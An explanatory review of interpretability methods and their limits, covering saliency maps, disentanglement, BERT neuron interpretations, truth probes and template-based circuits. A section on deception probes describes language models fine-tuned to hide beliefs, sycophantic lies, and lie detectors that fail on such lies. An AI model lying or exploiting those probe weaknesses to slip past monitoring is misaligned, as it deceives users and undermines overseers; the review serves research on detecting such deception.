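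Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that simple images make the test unfair. When a digit is the only thing in the picture, a sensible map of a random network might mark the digit too, so two similar maps don't prove that the method doesn't depend on the network. They designed tasks in which the maps of a trained network and a random one should differ. In one, they joined two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a network to classify only the object from one set of classes. Guided Backprop marked both halves for a random network, but only the espresso for the fine-tuned one.

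This shows that Guided Backprop can respond to what a network has learned, and that a richer picture can be a better test of a method than a plain one. The result is weaker evidence that the maps are accurate, because the researchers judged example maps by eye. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the randomisation test is too easy to pass, so it can't separate good methods from bad ones.

### Removing the marked pixels

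A harder test is whether the marked pixels carry the information that a network needs. If accuracy falls when those pixels are blanked out, the network may be failing simply because the altered images look like nothing in its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore trained new networks on the blanked images. With 90% of pixels blanked at random, the original ImageNet network got 0.5% of images right, while a network trained on such images got 63.5%. Accuracy on intact images was 76.7%.

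For each method, they ranked the pixels of every image, replaced the top-ranked ones with the average colour, and trained five networks from scratch. A good ranking should make accuracy fall faster than a random one does. These are the accuracies on ImageNet, in percent:

| How the removed pixels were chosen | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 72.7 | 69.1 | 63.5 |
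| Simple edge filter | 72.9 | 71.6 | 65.9 |
| Gradient | 72.9 | 71.0 | 66.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 | 72.0 | 68.2 |
| Guided Backprop | 72.3 | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (from gradients) | 69.4 | 41.6 | 11.1 |
| VarGrad (from gradients) | 69.2 | 39.2 | 10.4 |

At 90%, the three basic methods did worse than both chance and an edge filter that doesn't use the network. The plain gradient had passed the randomisation test, so a map can depend on a network's weights and still rank the pixels badly.

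The last two rows show that gradient maps can work on photographs. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both make 15 maps from noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of their values, and VarGrad takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the values without squaring them, still did worse than random. Part of the problem was therefore how the methods treated negative values. A strongly negative gradient can matter as much as a strongly positive one, but the basic rankings put it last. Squaring the values in a single map was enough to make the basic methods slightly better than random.

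The benchmark is limited because it measures the accuracy of a retrained network, not the one that the map explains. If the same information appears in several places, accuracy won't fall until all of them are removed. The pattern of blanked pixels may also reveal the answer, for example when the blanked area is shaped like a bird. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar split between methods in a smaller version of the test on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. Accuracy held up until 70% of the pixels were gone when Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop selected them, whereas GradCAM did identify important pixels.

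People also get little practical help from these maps. Leavitt and Morcos cite one study in which maps did not improve people's predictions of how a network would answer questions about images, and another in which they helped only a little.

### A digit and a distractor

Hooker and colleagues used only photographs, so their results can't show whether gradient maps work better on simpler images. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested both photographs and simpler images. They trained one network on only the top-ranked pixels of each image and another on only the bottom-ranked ones, then subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. A positive difference means the map puts the pixels in roughly the right order.

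The results did not get steadily worse as the images got richer. For fully connected networks, the difference was positive on photographs of house numbers and about zero on Fashion MNIST, the plainer of the two datasets. For larger convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever the networks were given less than 40% of the pixels, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful. Both the architecture and the data changed between the two sets of experiments.

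The researchers then built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which part of each image mattered. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 stacked with a meaningless square patch with lines through it. The digit is on top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest. Networks learned to name the digit with 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the patch almost never changed their answers. Yet the gradient maps highlighted the patch as well as the digit.

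The maps failed when the digit's position varied, but the patch alone did not cause the failure. In a control dataset, BlockMNIST-Top, every image still contained the patch, but the digit was always on top. When the same kinds of network were trained on these images, their maps highlighted the digit and left the patch dark. Five other methods, including Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop and SmoothGrad, showed the same pattern.

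Shah and colleagues call this "feature leakage". Because the digit can appear in either half of the image, the network has to respond to both, so a small change in either half could affect its score. The gradient correctly measures this sensitivity, but people read it as showing what the network relied on in this particular image.

They also proved a version of this for a simplified dataset. Each input is a row of $d$ blocks. One block in the first half carries the signal, and the rest contain only slight noise. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, there is a classifier that separates the two classes by the largest possible margin and whose gradient is equally large in every block where the signal could appear and zero in the others. The gradient therefore shows which blocks can carry the signal across the dataset, but not which one carries it in a given input.

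A different training method prevented the failure even when the digit's position varied. The researchers also trained networks on images altered slightly to fool them, a technique called adversarial training. On BlockMNIST, the gradient maps of these networks highlighted only the digit, wherever it was. Their maps also ranked pixels well on the four real datasets, though the networks were less accurate on ordinary images.

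The espresso-and-baboon experiment is harder to reconcile with feature leakage, because those objects also changed places and the maps looked right. Yona and Greenfeld looked at positive values in a few examples, whereas Shah and colleagues measured the size of the gradient, whatever its sign, over a whole test set. These different methods may explain the different results, but neither study tested this.

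Researchers still use the 2018 randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to HiT, a vision transformer designed to show how each patch of an image contributes to the answer, and found that the maps changed substantially when the weights were randomised. The test is easy to pass, so passing it is only a minimum requirement. BlockMNIST would be a more demanding check because it has a known right answer.

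### Position, size and shape

Research on disentangled representations was more ambitious than research on attribution maps. Its goal was to train networks in which each internal number stood for one thing that varies in the data. The usual test case was dSprites, a set of images that each show a white heart, ellipse or square on black. It contains one image for each of the 737,280 combinations of three shapes, six sizes, 40 angles and 32 × 32 positions.

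The standard tool was the variational autoencoder. One half of the network compresses an image into a few numbers, typically ten, and the other half rebuilds the image from them. A penalty encourages the numbers to be statistically independent of one another. The network is trained without labels for position or size, but in a good run, changing one number moves the sprite sideways and changing another makes it grow.

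Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that independence alone cannot produce this result. Suppose that two independent factors, position $z_1$ and size $z_2$, both follow the same bell curve. Now define

$$u = (z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}, \qquad v = (z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}.$$

$u$ and $v$ are also independent, with the same bell curve. A network that draws images from $u$ and $v$ can produce the same images, equally often, as one that uses position and size. But changing $u$ both moves and enlarges the sprite. A method given only the images cannot determine which description is correct.

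The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors with a probability density. There are always infinitely many ways to remix them so that every new factor depends on every old one almost everywhere, without changing the distribution. Disentanglement may still be possible in practice, but it requires assumptions about both the model and the data. The proof applies to sprites as much as to photographs, so when a method worked on sprites, its built-in biases must have happened to suit them.

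The researchers then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets with 50 random seeds for each setting. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. No measure that works without labels reliably identified the good runs. With sprites, a researcher can score every run against the known factors and keep the best, but this isn't possible with ordinary photographs because they don't come with a list of factors.

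The study tested the effect of irrelevant detail by including datasets whose sprites had random colours, noisy backgrounds or backgrounds cut from Munch's *The Scream*. Settings that worked well on plain sprites also worked well on coloured ones, but settings did not carry over in this way between the other datasets. Overall, settings chosen on one dataset matched or beat a random choice 80.7% of the time on the same data with a new seed, and 59.3% of the time on a different dataset. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), covered over 14,000 models and eight datasets and reached the same main conclusions.

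### From sprites to real scenes

Gondal and colleagues (2019) tested whether real cameras made the problem harder in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*. They built a closed stage where a robotic arm held up 3D-printed objects, and varied seven factors: the object's colour, shape and size, the camera height, the background colour and the angles of two joints in the arm. They photographed all 1,036,800 combinations and made two computer-generated copies of the set, one realistic and one crude.

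Models trained on the photographs rebuilt their images less accurately than models trained on simulated ones, but they did not necessarily separate the factors less well. *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) reports scores for one standard method on these data, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The method scored 0.580 when trained and tested on realistic simulations, and 0.579 when trained and tested on photographs. When the training and test images came from different sets, the score fell to between 0.34 and 0.36. So photographs were no harder to disentangle than simulated images for a network trained on them, but the representation failed when the network was tested on a different kind of image.

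Gondal and colleagues also found that networks transferred from realistic simulations to photographs usually still got the background, the camera height and the arm's pose right, but often got the object wrong. Even the best models had trouble telling a pyramid from a cone or olive from brown. Changing the background alters many more pixels than changing the object, so a network that learns by reconstructing images reduces its error more by encoding the background.

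These were real photographs, but the scenes were as orderly as the sprites. The designers chose the seven factors and photographed every combination, so the factors were independent. In an ordinary photograph, nobody knows how many factors there are, and they don't vary independently. Skis, for example, tend to appear with snow. The experiment therefore tested the effects of cameras and lighting but left unknown and dependent factors for later work.

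More recent research still faces that problem. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) acknowledges that most methods, including its own, assume that the researcher knows the factors in advance. It adds that methods with theoretical guarantees work only on simple datasets, while its own method performs well but has no guarantee. However, *The 1st International Workshop on Disentangled Representation Learning for Controllable Generation (DRL4Real)* (2025) reports significant progress beyond synthetic benchmarks, with applications to autonomous driving and recordings of brain activity.

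In *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA*, Cunningham (2026) writes that large image encoders trained without labels often learn features that behave as if disentangled, even though the encoders were not designed for this, while methods that were designed for it have not consistently produced useful features. There is no general theory of why the encoders' features should count as separate factors. Cunningham proposes looking for factors around one data point at a time, rather than one set for the whole dataset. This requires the probability density of the data near that point. He knew the density exactly in his experiments because he generated the data from known sources, but researchers would have to estimate it for photographs.

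## Explanations drawn from one slice of the possible inputs

The dSprites images cover every combination of their factors, but no collection of text covers everything people might write, so anyone who studies a language model has to choose which text to run through it.

### One neuron, four corpora

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much this choice matters for Google's language model BERT. They gave a standard copy of the model, with no further training, 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT's last layer summarises each sentence as a list of 768 numbers. The researchers treated each position as a neuron and looked at the ten sentences that activated each one most strongly.

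The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly had different subjects in different datasets. Among the Quora questions, they were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the question-answering passages, they described dated events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the novels, they described characters pulling things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. A researcher who had only the Quora questions might well have concluded that the neuron detected song titles.

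To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained a neuron's top sentences, the top sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mixture of all 768 neurons), or a random sample of sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether it was a random sample.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
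|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most active for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Most active for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns also changed between corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

The most damaging part of this result is that random directions, which nobody had any reason to think meaningful, did just as well as neurons. Their patterns also covered about as many of the ten sentences (6.9 on average, against 6.8 for neurons). If the researchers had compared neurons only with random sentences, the neurons would have looked very meaningful, at 80% against 14%. A clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore no evidence that the neuron is special, because this method would make neurons look meaningful whether or not they are. The result doesn't show that neurons are meaningless,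 a question that researchers reopened in 2026, and the samples were small.

### Why almost any direction seems to mean something

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each corpus occupies its own region of activation space, so a linear classifier could usually identify which corpus a sentence came from. Within a region, sentences with similar activations tend to have similar content.

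Suppose a model had only two neurons, so each sentence's activations were a pair of numbers. On Quora, questions about songs are near (5, 9) and questions about careers are near (2, 8). In an encyclopedia, sentences about battles are near (5, 1) and sentences about rivers are near (2, 2). The first neuron's top sentences are about songs on Quora and battles in the encyclopedia, although its activation is about 5 for both. Each list of top sentences looks coherent because it comes from a single cluster. Projections onto most other directions would also be highest for a single cluster, so those directions would produce coherent lists too.

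The measurements broadly support this account. The distances between the top sentences were more like those between close neighbours when annotators found a pattern than when they found none. This difference was clear overall but weaker in the two Wikipedia corpora. Unusual sentences also contributed. The 1% of Quora questions that lay farthest from the others took 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in 56 of them. But the illusion persisted without these outliers. Some of the patterns may have come from the annotators themselves, since one found 1.6 patterns per set and another found 0.56.

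The researchers distinguish three ways in which a model could represent a concept:

- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving in that direction leads to more sentences about mathematics, say.
- A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region where one dataset's sentences lie.
- A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction along which the concept becomes steadily more common.

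They then searched for global concepts, using single words as a rough stand-in. They sorted the sentences in a corpus by a neuron's activation, divided them into five equal groups, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. By chance, this would happen about 1.7% of the time. Within a single corpus, it happened for 23% to 30% of the combinations of neuron and word. It happened in all four corpora for only 1.9%, but that is still far more than chance would produce. BERT therefore seems to have some global directions, often for common words such as "can", "is" and "she". However, most of the regularities a researcher would find in one corpus, though real, are specific to that corpus or a few like it, so a description of them is accurate only if it names the corpus.

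### Truth probes beyond simple statements

Probes avoid the guesswork of reading top sentences because the researcher labels the training examples, but those examples are also a narrow slice of the possible inputs. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark deliberately used simple statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", with one template per dataset. In the larger Llama 2 models, the activations for true and false statements formed clearly separate groups. The direction from false to true was often, but not always, similar across datasets. For "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", the directions were opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model but agreed in the 70-billion-parameter model.

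Marks and Tegmark suggest that a probe trained only on statements without "not" could detect whether two names are closely associated, instead of whether the statement is true, and score just as well. For example, "The city of Paris is in France" is true and pairs two closely associated names, but "The city of Paris is not in France" pairs the same names and is false. This explanation is plausible because the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigned to a statement had a correlation of 0.85 with its truth for plain statements about cities, but −0.63 for statements with "not". Detecting association instead of truth could explain why Levinstein and Herrmann found that earlier probes failed on negated statements.

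The failure also depends on which layer of the network the probe reads, as Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) showed in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on plain statements about cities were nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0, while probes from the middle layers did well. Tests on plain statements alone would have given no reason to prefer the middle layers.

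*Probing the Geometry of Truth*, which disputes Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion, counted any score above 0.5 on negated statements as a success. Such a score shows that a probe doesn't get true and false backwards, but not that it would be useful.

Other changes to the statements lowered probe scores even in the later layers. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." These require the same knowledge as the simple statements, plus counting. On statements listing five cities, a probe trained on two-city statements scored 0.57, while a probe trained on five-city statements scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about truth that the first probe missed. The researchers did not vary length separately from difficulty, so the longer statements may have contributed to the failure.

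For simple facts, probes trained with the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement pointed in almost entirely different directions from probes trained without it. Yet the question made some probes more general. With the question added, probes trained on one-step arithmetic, such as "37 + 15 = 52", classified the simple facts about cities perfectly.

Results were also mixed when the topic changed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one question-answering dataset failed to transfer to others. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), a probe trained on word definitions, which span many topics, transferred better than one trained on the locations of cities.

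*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that these results are compatible because models have both general and specialised truth directions. The researchers trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. The probes did equally badly when the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person and the researchers counted true statements as the lies. A probe for literal truth should arguably fail that second test, so the sycophancy result is more informative.

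A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them. So when a probe trained on a narrower set fails to transfer, the model may still have a general truth direction that the narrower set didn't reveal. However, the combined probe was trained on examples of every kind of statement in the test, so its success doesn't show that it would work on a new kind. The model also may not use the general direction. In a smaller Llama model, pushing activations along most of the specialised directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, while pushing them along the general direction slightly reduced it.

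### Different kinds of lie

Much of the interest in truth probes comes from the hope that they can detect when a model is lying. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a deception probe on simple facts, each preceded by an instruction to pretend to be honest or deceptive. The probe seemed to detect much more elaborate deception, such as concealing insider trading.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of probe on ten deception datasets with Gemma 2 9B. Its average AUROC was 0.689, and it scored 0.374 on a dataset in which pressure leads the model to contradict facts it knows. Probes trained directly on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations did distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. The researchers then trained probes with dozens of other pairs of instructions. The best single probe raised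 the average only to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset, from those trained with instructions aimed at particular kinds of deception, raised it to 0.797, which is an upper limit because the researchers chose after seeing the results.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested in *Did you lie?* whether probes that detect lies told on instruction also detect lies that a model has learned to tell in training. They fine-tuned models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and kept only cases where the model's written reasoning revealed the belief. On instructed lies, a probe like Goldowsky-Dill's had a median accuracy of 0.85, averaged over lies and honest answers. On the fine-tuned models, this fell to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. The accuracy of a new probe, which reads the activations as the model answers the follow-up question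 "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

Cooney and colleagues then tested whether the special training or the kind of lie caused the probes' poor results, by instructing models without that training to hide the user's gender. The older probe still scored close to chance, so it had trouble with this kind of lie even without the training. The new probe scored 0.85, which suggests that the training caused its drop. The researchers also found an error in the code behind the 2025 result. Correcting it reduced the share of lies that the original probe caught from at least 96% to 73%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, so the error had inflated its early success. More encouragingly, detection of instructed lies improved with model capability across 31 models.

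In role-play, the answer a model is supposed to give can be false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on models answering factual questions as flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other characters with false beliefs. In Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 at telling these answers from the model's normal, correct ones. But a probe could have done that by recognising the instruction to play a character. When both the true and the false answers followed the same instruction, the did-you-lie probe's score fell from 0.90 to 0.33, while the scores of two other probes hardly changed.

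### Predicting what happens when the inputs change

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. Biderman and colleagues argue more generally that scientific theories earn confidence by correctly predicting data that nobody has yet seen. Together, these ideas suggest a stricter test, which is to state what the explanation predicts before changing one property of the inputs. If neuron 221 detects song titles, it should also respond to them in novels. A truth probe's output should stay the same when something other than truth changes.

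Von Klinski and colleagues ran several tests like this. In one, the model had to answer a question such as "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke this instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, most of them below 0.2, so they were apparently detecting whether the answer followed the instruction more than whether it was true. The exception completely reversed true and false on another of the tests.

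The researchers used this diagnosis to build a better probe. They added training examples in which the system prompt told the model to give the wrong answer, which separated obedience from truth. The new probe scored perfectly on all three of their tests, which is unsurprising because they had designed its training data with those tests in mind. It also scored 0.976 on the role-play answers, where the same instruction came before true and false answers. That score is better evidence because the probe's training data contained no role-play characters.

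Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, removed a different set of shortcuts. A probe that judges a model's answers might rely on their length or style, so the researchers added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether that word was accurate. Each kind of answer appeared equally often with an accurate and an inaccurate label, so length or style alone could not help. They trained the probes only on the quiz dataset TriviaQA and tested them on two other datasets, using three small models. The new probes beat ordinary ones in five of six cases, with scores from 0.57 to 0.74. On TriviaQA, the ordinary probes did better in two of the three models, so a researcher with only that dataset would often have chosen the probe that transferred less well. The two kinds of probe also read different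 tokens, which may explain some of the difference.

These successes all involve shifts that somebody anticipated. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) show that a probe can work under one shift and fail under another. They trained a factuality probe on Gemma 3 27B, and the probe's classifications reversed when they told the model that it was "opposite day". Adding opposite-day examples to the training data produced a probe that worked with and without the instruction. But when they replayed a conversation in which the model came to describe itself as conscious, the new probe's classifications reversed on questions about consciousness and stayed roughly the same on general science questions. A conversation about chakras had a similar effect.

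The model's own answers also changed. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to 0%, so the probe may have been tracking the role the model was playing. When two characters argued about whether they were conscious, the probe's verdicts switched with the speaker. Science fiction stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, but they draw the same lesson as the BERT study. Unlike in that study, the meaning of a direction changed within a single conversation.

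Passing a set of controlled tests also doesn't guarantee success on other inputs. In Gemma 4 31B, the did-you-lie probe was nearly perfect on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests but scored 0.171 on the role-play answers. They expect their own probe also has weaknesses they have not found.

More data cannot remove this problem completely, for a reason that is easy to see in a linear probe. Such a probe gives an activation $h$ the score $w \cdot h$, where $w$ is a list of learned weights. Suppose that the training examples have no component along some direction $u$, so that $u \cdot h = 0$ for all of them. Then for any number $c$,

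$$(w + cu)\cdot h = w \cdot h$$

on every training example. A new input with $u \cdot h = 2$ would get scores that differ by $2c$, and nothing in the training data shows which score is right. Common training methods keep the weights small, which usually means ignoring $u$. The probe then misses anything that $u$ reveals about truth on other inputs.

Real datasets come close to this situation. Ying and colleagues estimate that their activations vary substantially along fewer than 100 directions in a space of 8,192 dimensions. Bhandari and colleagues tested how much worse a probe does without the minor directions. In Gemma 2 2B, they kept only the 16 directions, out of 2,304, that accounted for most of the activations on TriviaQA. A probe restricted to these kept 72% of its advantage over chance on TriviaQA and 75% on a second dataset, but did no better than chance on the third, which asks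 about obscure people and things.

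## Circuits found on sentence templates

Activation patching works best with pairs of prompts that match token for token except in one detail, so researchers who look for circuits usually generate prompts from templates in which only the names, objects or numbers vary. This makes the measurements clean, but the inputs are even less varied than the statements in most truth-probe datasets.

The best-known circuit of this kind comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". The researchers generated 100,000 sentences from 15 templates, and the model gave the recipient's name a higher probability than the giver's in 99.3% of them.

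### How the circuit finds Mary

A simple algorithm solves the task in three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Remove any name that appears more than once.
3. Output the name that is left.

Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads, out of 144 in the model, that seemed to work in this way. Three kinds of head do most of the work:

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend back to the first one and record that the name is a repeat.
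- S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) act at the last token. They pick up this record and steer the next group of heads away from John.
- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The evidence for the name movers is especially direct. The more they attended to a name, the more they raised its score, with a correlation above 0.81. The researchers also calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with below 20% for an average head.

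The other heads complicate this account. Induction heads, which usually copy what followed an earlier occurrence of a word, provide a second way to detect that John is a repeat. Two "negative" name movers lower the score of the correct name, perhaps to prevent overconfident predictions. Backup name movers do little until a researcher ablates the regular ones, and then they take over the copying. Ablating one head at a time could therefore miss them.

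Wang and colleagues did not analyse the MLP layers. They reported that the model still did well when they removed any single MLP except the first, but could not do the task when they removed all the later ones together. They also reported that the circuit failed their strictest tests of whether it contained everything the model uses.

To run the circuit on its own, the researchers replaced all activations outside it with averages taken from sentences with three different names, such as John, Mary and Paul. A name always repeats in the original sentences, so averages over those would have preserved the information that there was a repeat. This choice had an unexpected effect when other researchers tried the circuit on new sentences.

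### Sentences that should break the algorithm

In 2024, other researchers tested the circuit on sentences in which Mary's name also repeats, like "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary was tired. John gave a drink to". The three-step algorithm should fail on these sentences, because removing every repeated name leaves nothing to output, but GPT-2 still tends to predict Mary.

They measured faithfulness by dividing the circuit's average preference for the right name by the full model's. A score of 1 means the two preferences are equally strong. They also searched for new circuits on the new sentences and compared them with the original circuit.

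| Sentences | Times "Mary" appears | Faithfulness of the original circuit | Connections that the new circuit shares with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original template | 1 | 0.895 | – |
| Mary repeated once | 2 | 1.285 | 92% |
| Mary repeated twice | 3 | 2.586 | 85% |

On the hardest sentences, the circuit's preference for Mary was more than two and a half times as strong as that of the model it was supposed to explain. The ablation procedure caused much of this result, so it does not show that the circuit generalised very well.

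Wang and colleagues defined the circuit as a set of heads at particular tokens. It includes the duplicate token heads at the second "John", but not at the second "Mary". When researchers run the circuit alone, they replace the activity at the second "Mary" with averages from sentences in which no name repeats. The ablated model therefore detects only the repeat of John, so it removes John and leaves Mary as the only name. The full model detects both repeats, so its preference for Mary is weaker. The researchers called this "S2 hacking", after the label S2 for the second mention of the subject.

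The high scores therefore don't show that the three-step algorithm works on these sentences, because the ablation had changed the problem back into one the algorithm could solve. A score well above 1 should have been a warning anyway, since an explanation that outperforms the model doesn't describe what the model does.

The newly discovered circuits give better evidence of generalisation, since they included every component of the original circuit and differed mainly in having some extra incoming connections. The 26 heads therefore matter beyond the original template, even though the three-step description of them does not apply there. It is still unclear whether the heads do the same thing on the new sentences, because a circuit diagram shows which components are connected but not what information passes between them.

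### The worst cases

Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's faithfulness varies a lot from prompt to prompt, even on its own templates. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which it fails worst. They tested two other published circuits the same way. The "greater-than" circuit in GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a number above 94. The "docstring" circuit, in a four-layer model without MLPs, predicts the next parameter name in the documentation of a Python function.

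They compared the probabilities that the model and the circuit gave to every possible next token. If the model gives token $t$ the probability $M(t)$ and the circuit gives it $C(t)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

$$D = \sum_t M(t)\,\ln\frac{M(t)}{C(t)}.$$

The divergence is 0 when the circuit's probabilities match the model's exactly. Suppose the only possible answers are John and Mary, and the model gives Mary 90%. If the circuit gives her 60%, the divergence is about 0.2. If it gives her 0.1%, the divergence is about 5.9.

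Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso gave the components outside the circuit their activations from another sentence instead of average activations. In the milder version of the test, the two sentences differed only in details the task depends on, such as the names. In the harsher version, they could also differ in details that shouldn't matter, such as the object and the place. Each version used a million sentence pairs.

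| Circuit | Mean, matched pairs | 99th percentile, matched | Worst, matched | Mean, unmatched pairs | Worst, unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The matched pairs are the fairer test because they resemble the conditions under which researchers found the circuits. The indirect-object circuit's output stayed fairly close to GPT-2's on most of them, but in its worst failures the circuit predicted the opposite name. In one sentence, Stephen and Jacob had fun at a house and Jacob gave away a necklace. GPT-2 predicted Stephen as the recipient, while the circuit confidently predicted Jacob.

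In eight of the ten cases where the circuit matched the model worst, the gift was a kiss, a necklace or a ring, although these were only three of the eight possible objects. The researchers also found more failures with romantic objects in the full sample. They suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, but they did not identify those parts. Romance probably does not explain all the failures, since the other two cases involved a basketball and all ten sentences described people having "a lot of fun" somewhere.

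The unmatched pairs test whether only the names matter, as the algorithm implies. If so, it should make little difference whether the rest of the model has information about a drink in a garden or a necklace in a restaurant, but the mean divergence rose almost ninefold. This shows that the circuit depends on the rest of the model to supply a consistent background. It doesn't show that GPT-2 uses the object to identify the recipient, because contradictory information could disrupt the circuit in other ways.

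The greater-than circuit held up much better, so a circuit found on a template doesn't have to be fragile. Even in the ten worst unmatched cases, its top answer was always the same as GPT-2's. Its errors were largest when the starting year was very late in the century. This is because GPT-2 then has only a few valid answers, while the replacement sentence, with a year such as 1601, allows almost any number.

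Testing for rare failures doesn't require a huge sample. If a researcher draws 1,049 pairs at random, about ten should come from the worst 1%, and the chance that fewer than six do is only 5%. So, with 95% confidence, the sixth-largest divergence in the sample is at least as large as the true 99th percentile. This bound holds only for the distribution the researcher samples from, which here contained eight objects.

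### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

The same approach has also had only partial success in a model about 600 times as large as GPT-2 small. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Google DeepMind's Chinchilla answers multiple-choice exam questions. They looked only at how the model gets from the right answer text to the right letter, not at how it knows the answer. That step is hard for smaller models. The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 26%, about chance, when it had to name the letter, and 32% when the researchers scored the answer texts instead. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% and 65% respectively.

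The important components were easy to find. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP blocks, and 45 of these accounted for 80% of the direct effect in favour of the right letter. Patching these 45 together recovered almost all of the model's performance. The researchers could not explain why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects.

Working out what the components represent was harder. Lieberum and colleagues focused on "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it. On ordinary questions, they could compress the information that each head uses to choose a letter, and the information it copies, to three dimensions each without hurting performance. The compressed information seemed to encode a position in a list, such as "third item".

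If the heads used only each option's position in the list, a head that finds the third item should find it whether the options are labelled A, B, C and D or with four random letters. But when the researchers randomised the labels, list position explained only part of the heads' behaviour. The heads probably also use something specific to the familiar labels. Those labels always appear in the same order in ordinary exam questions, so a test on those questions alone could not have separated the two explanations.

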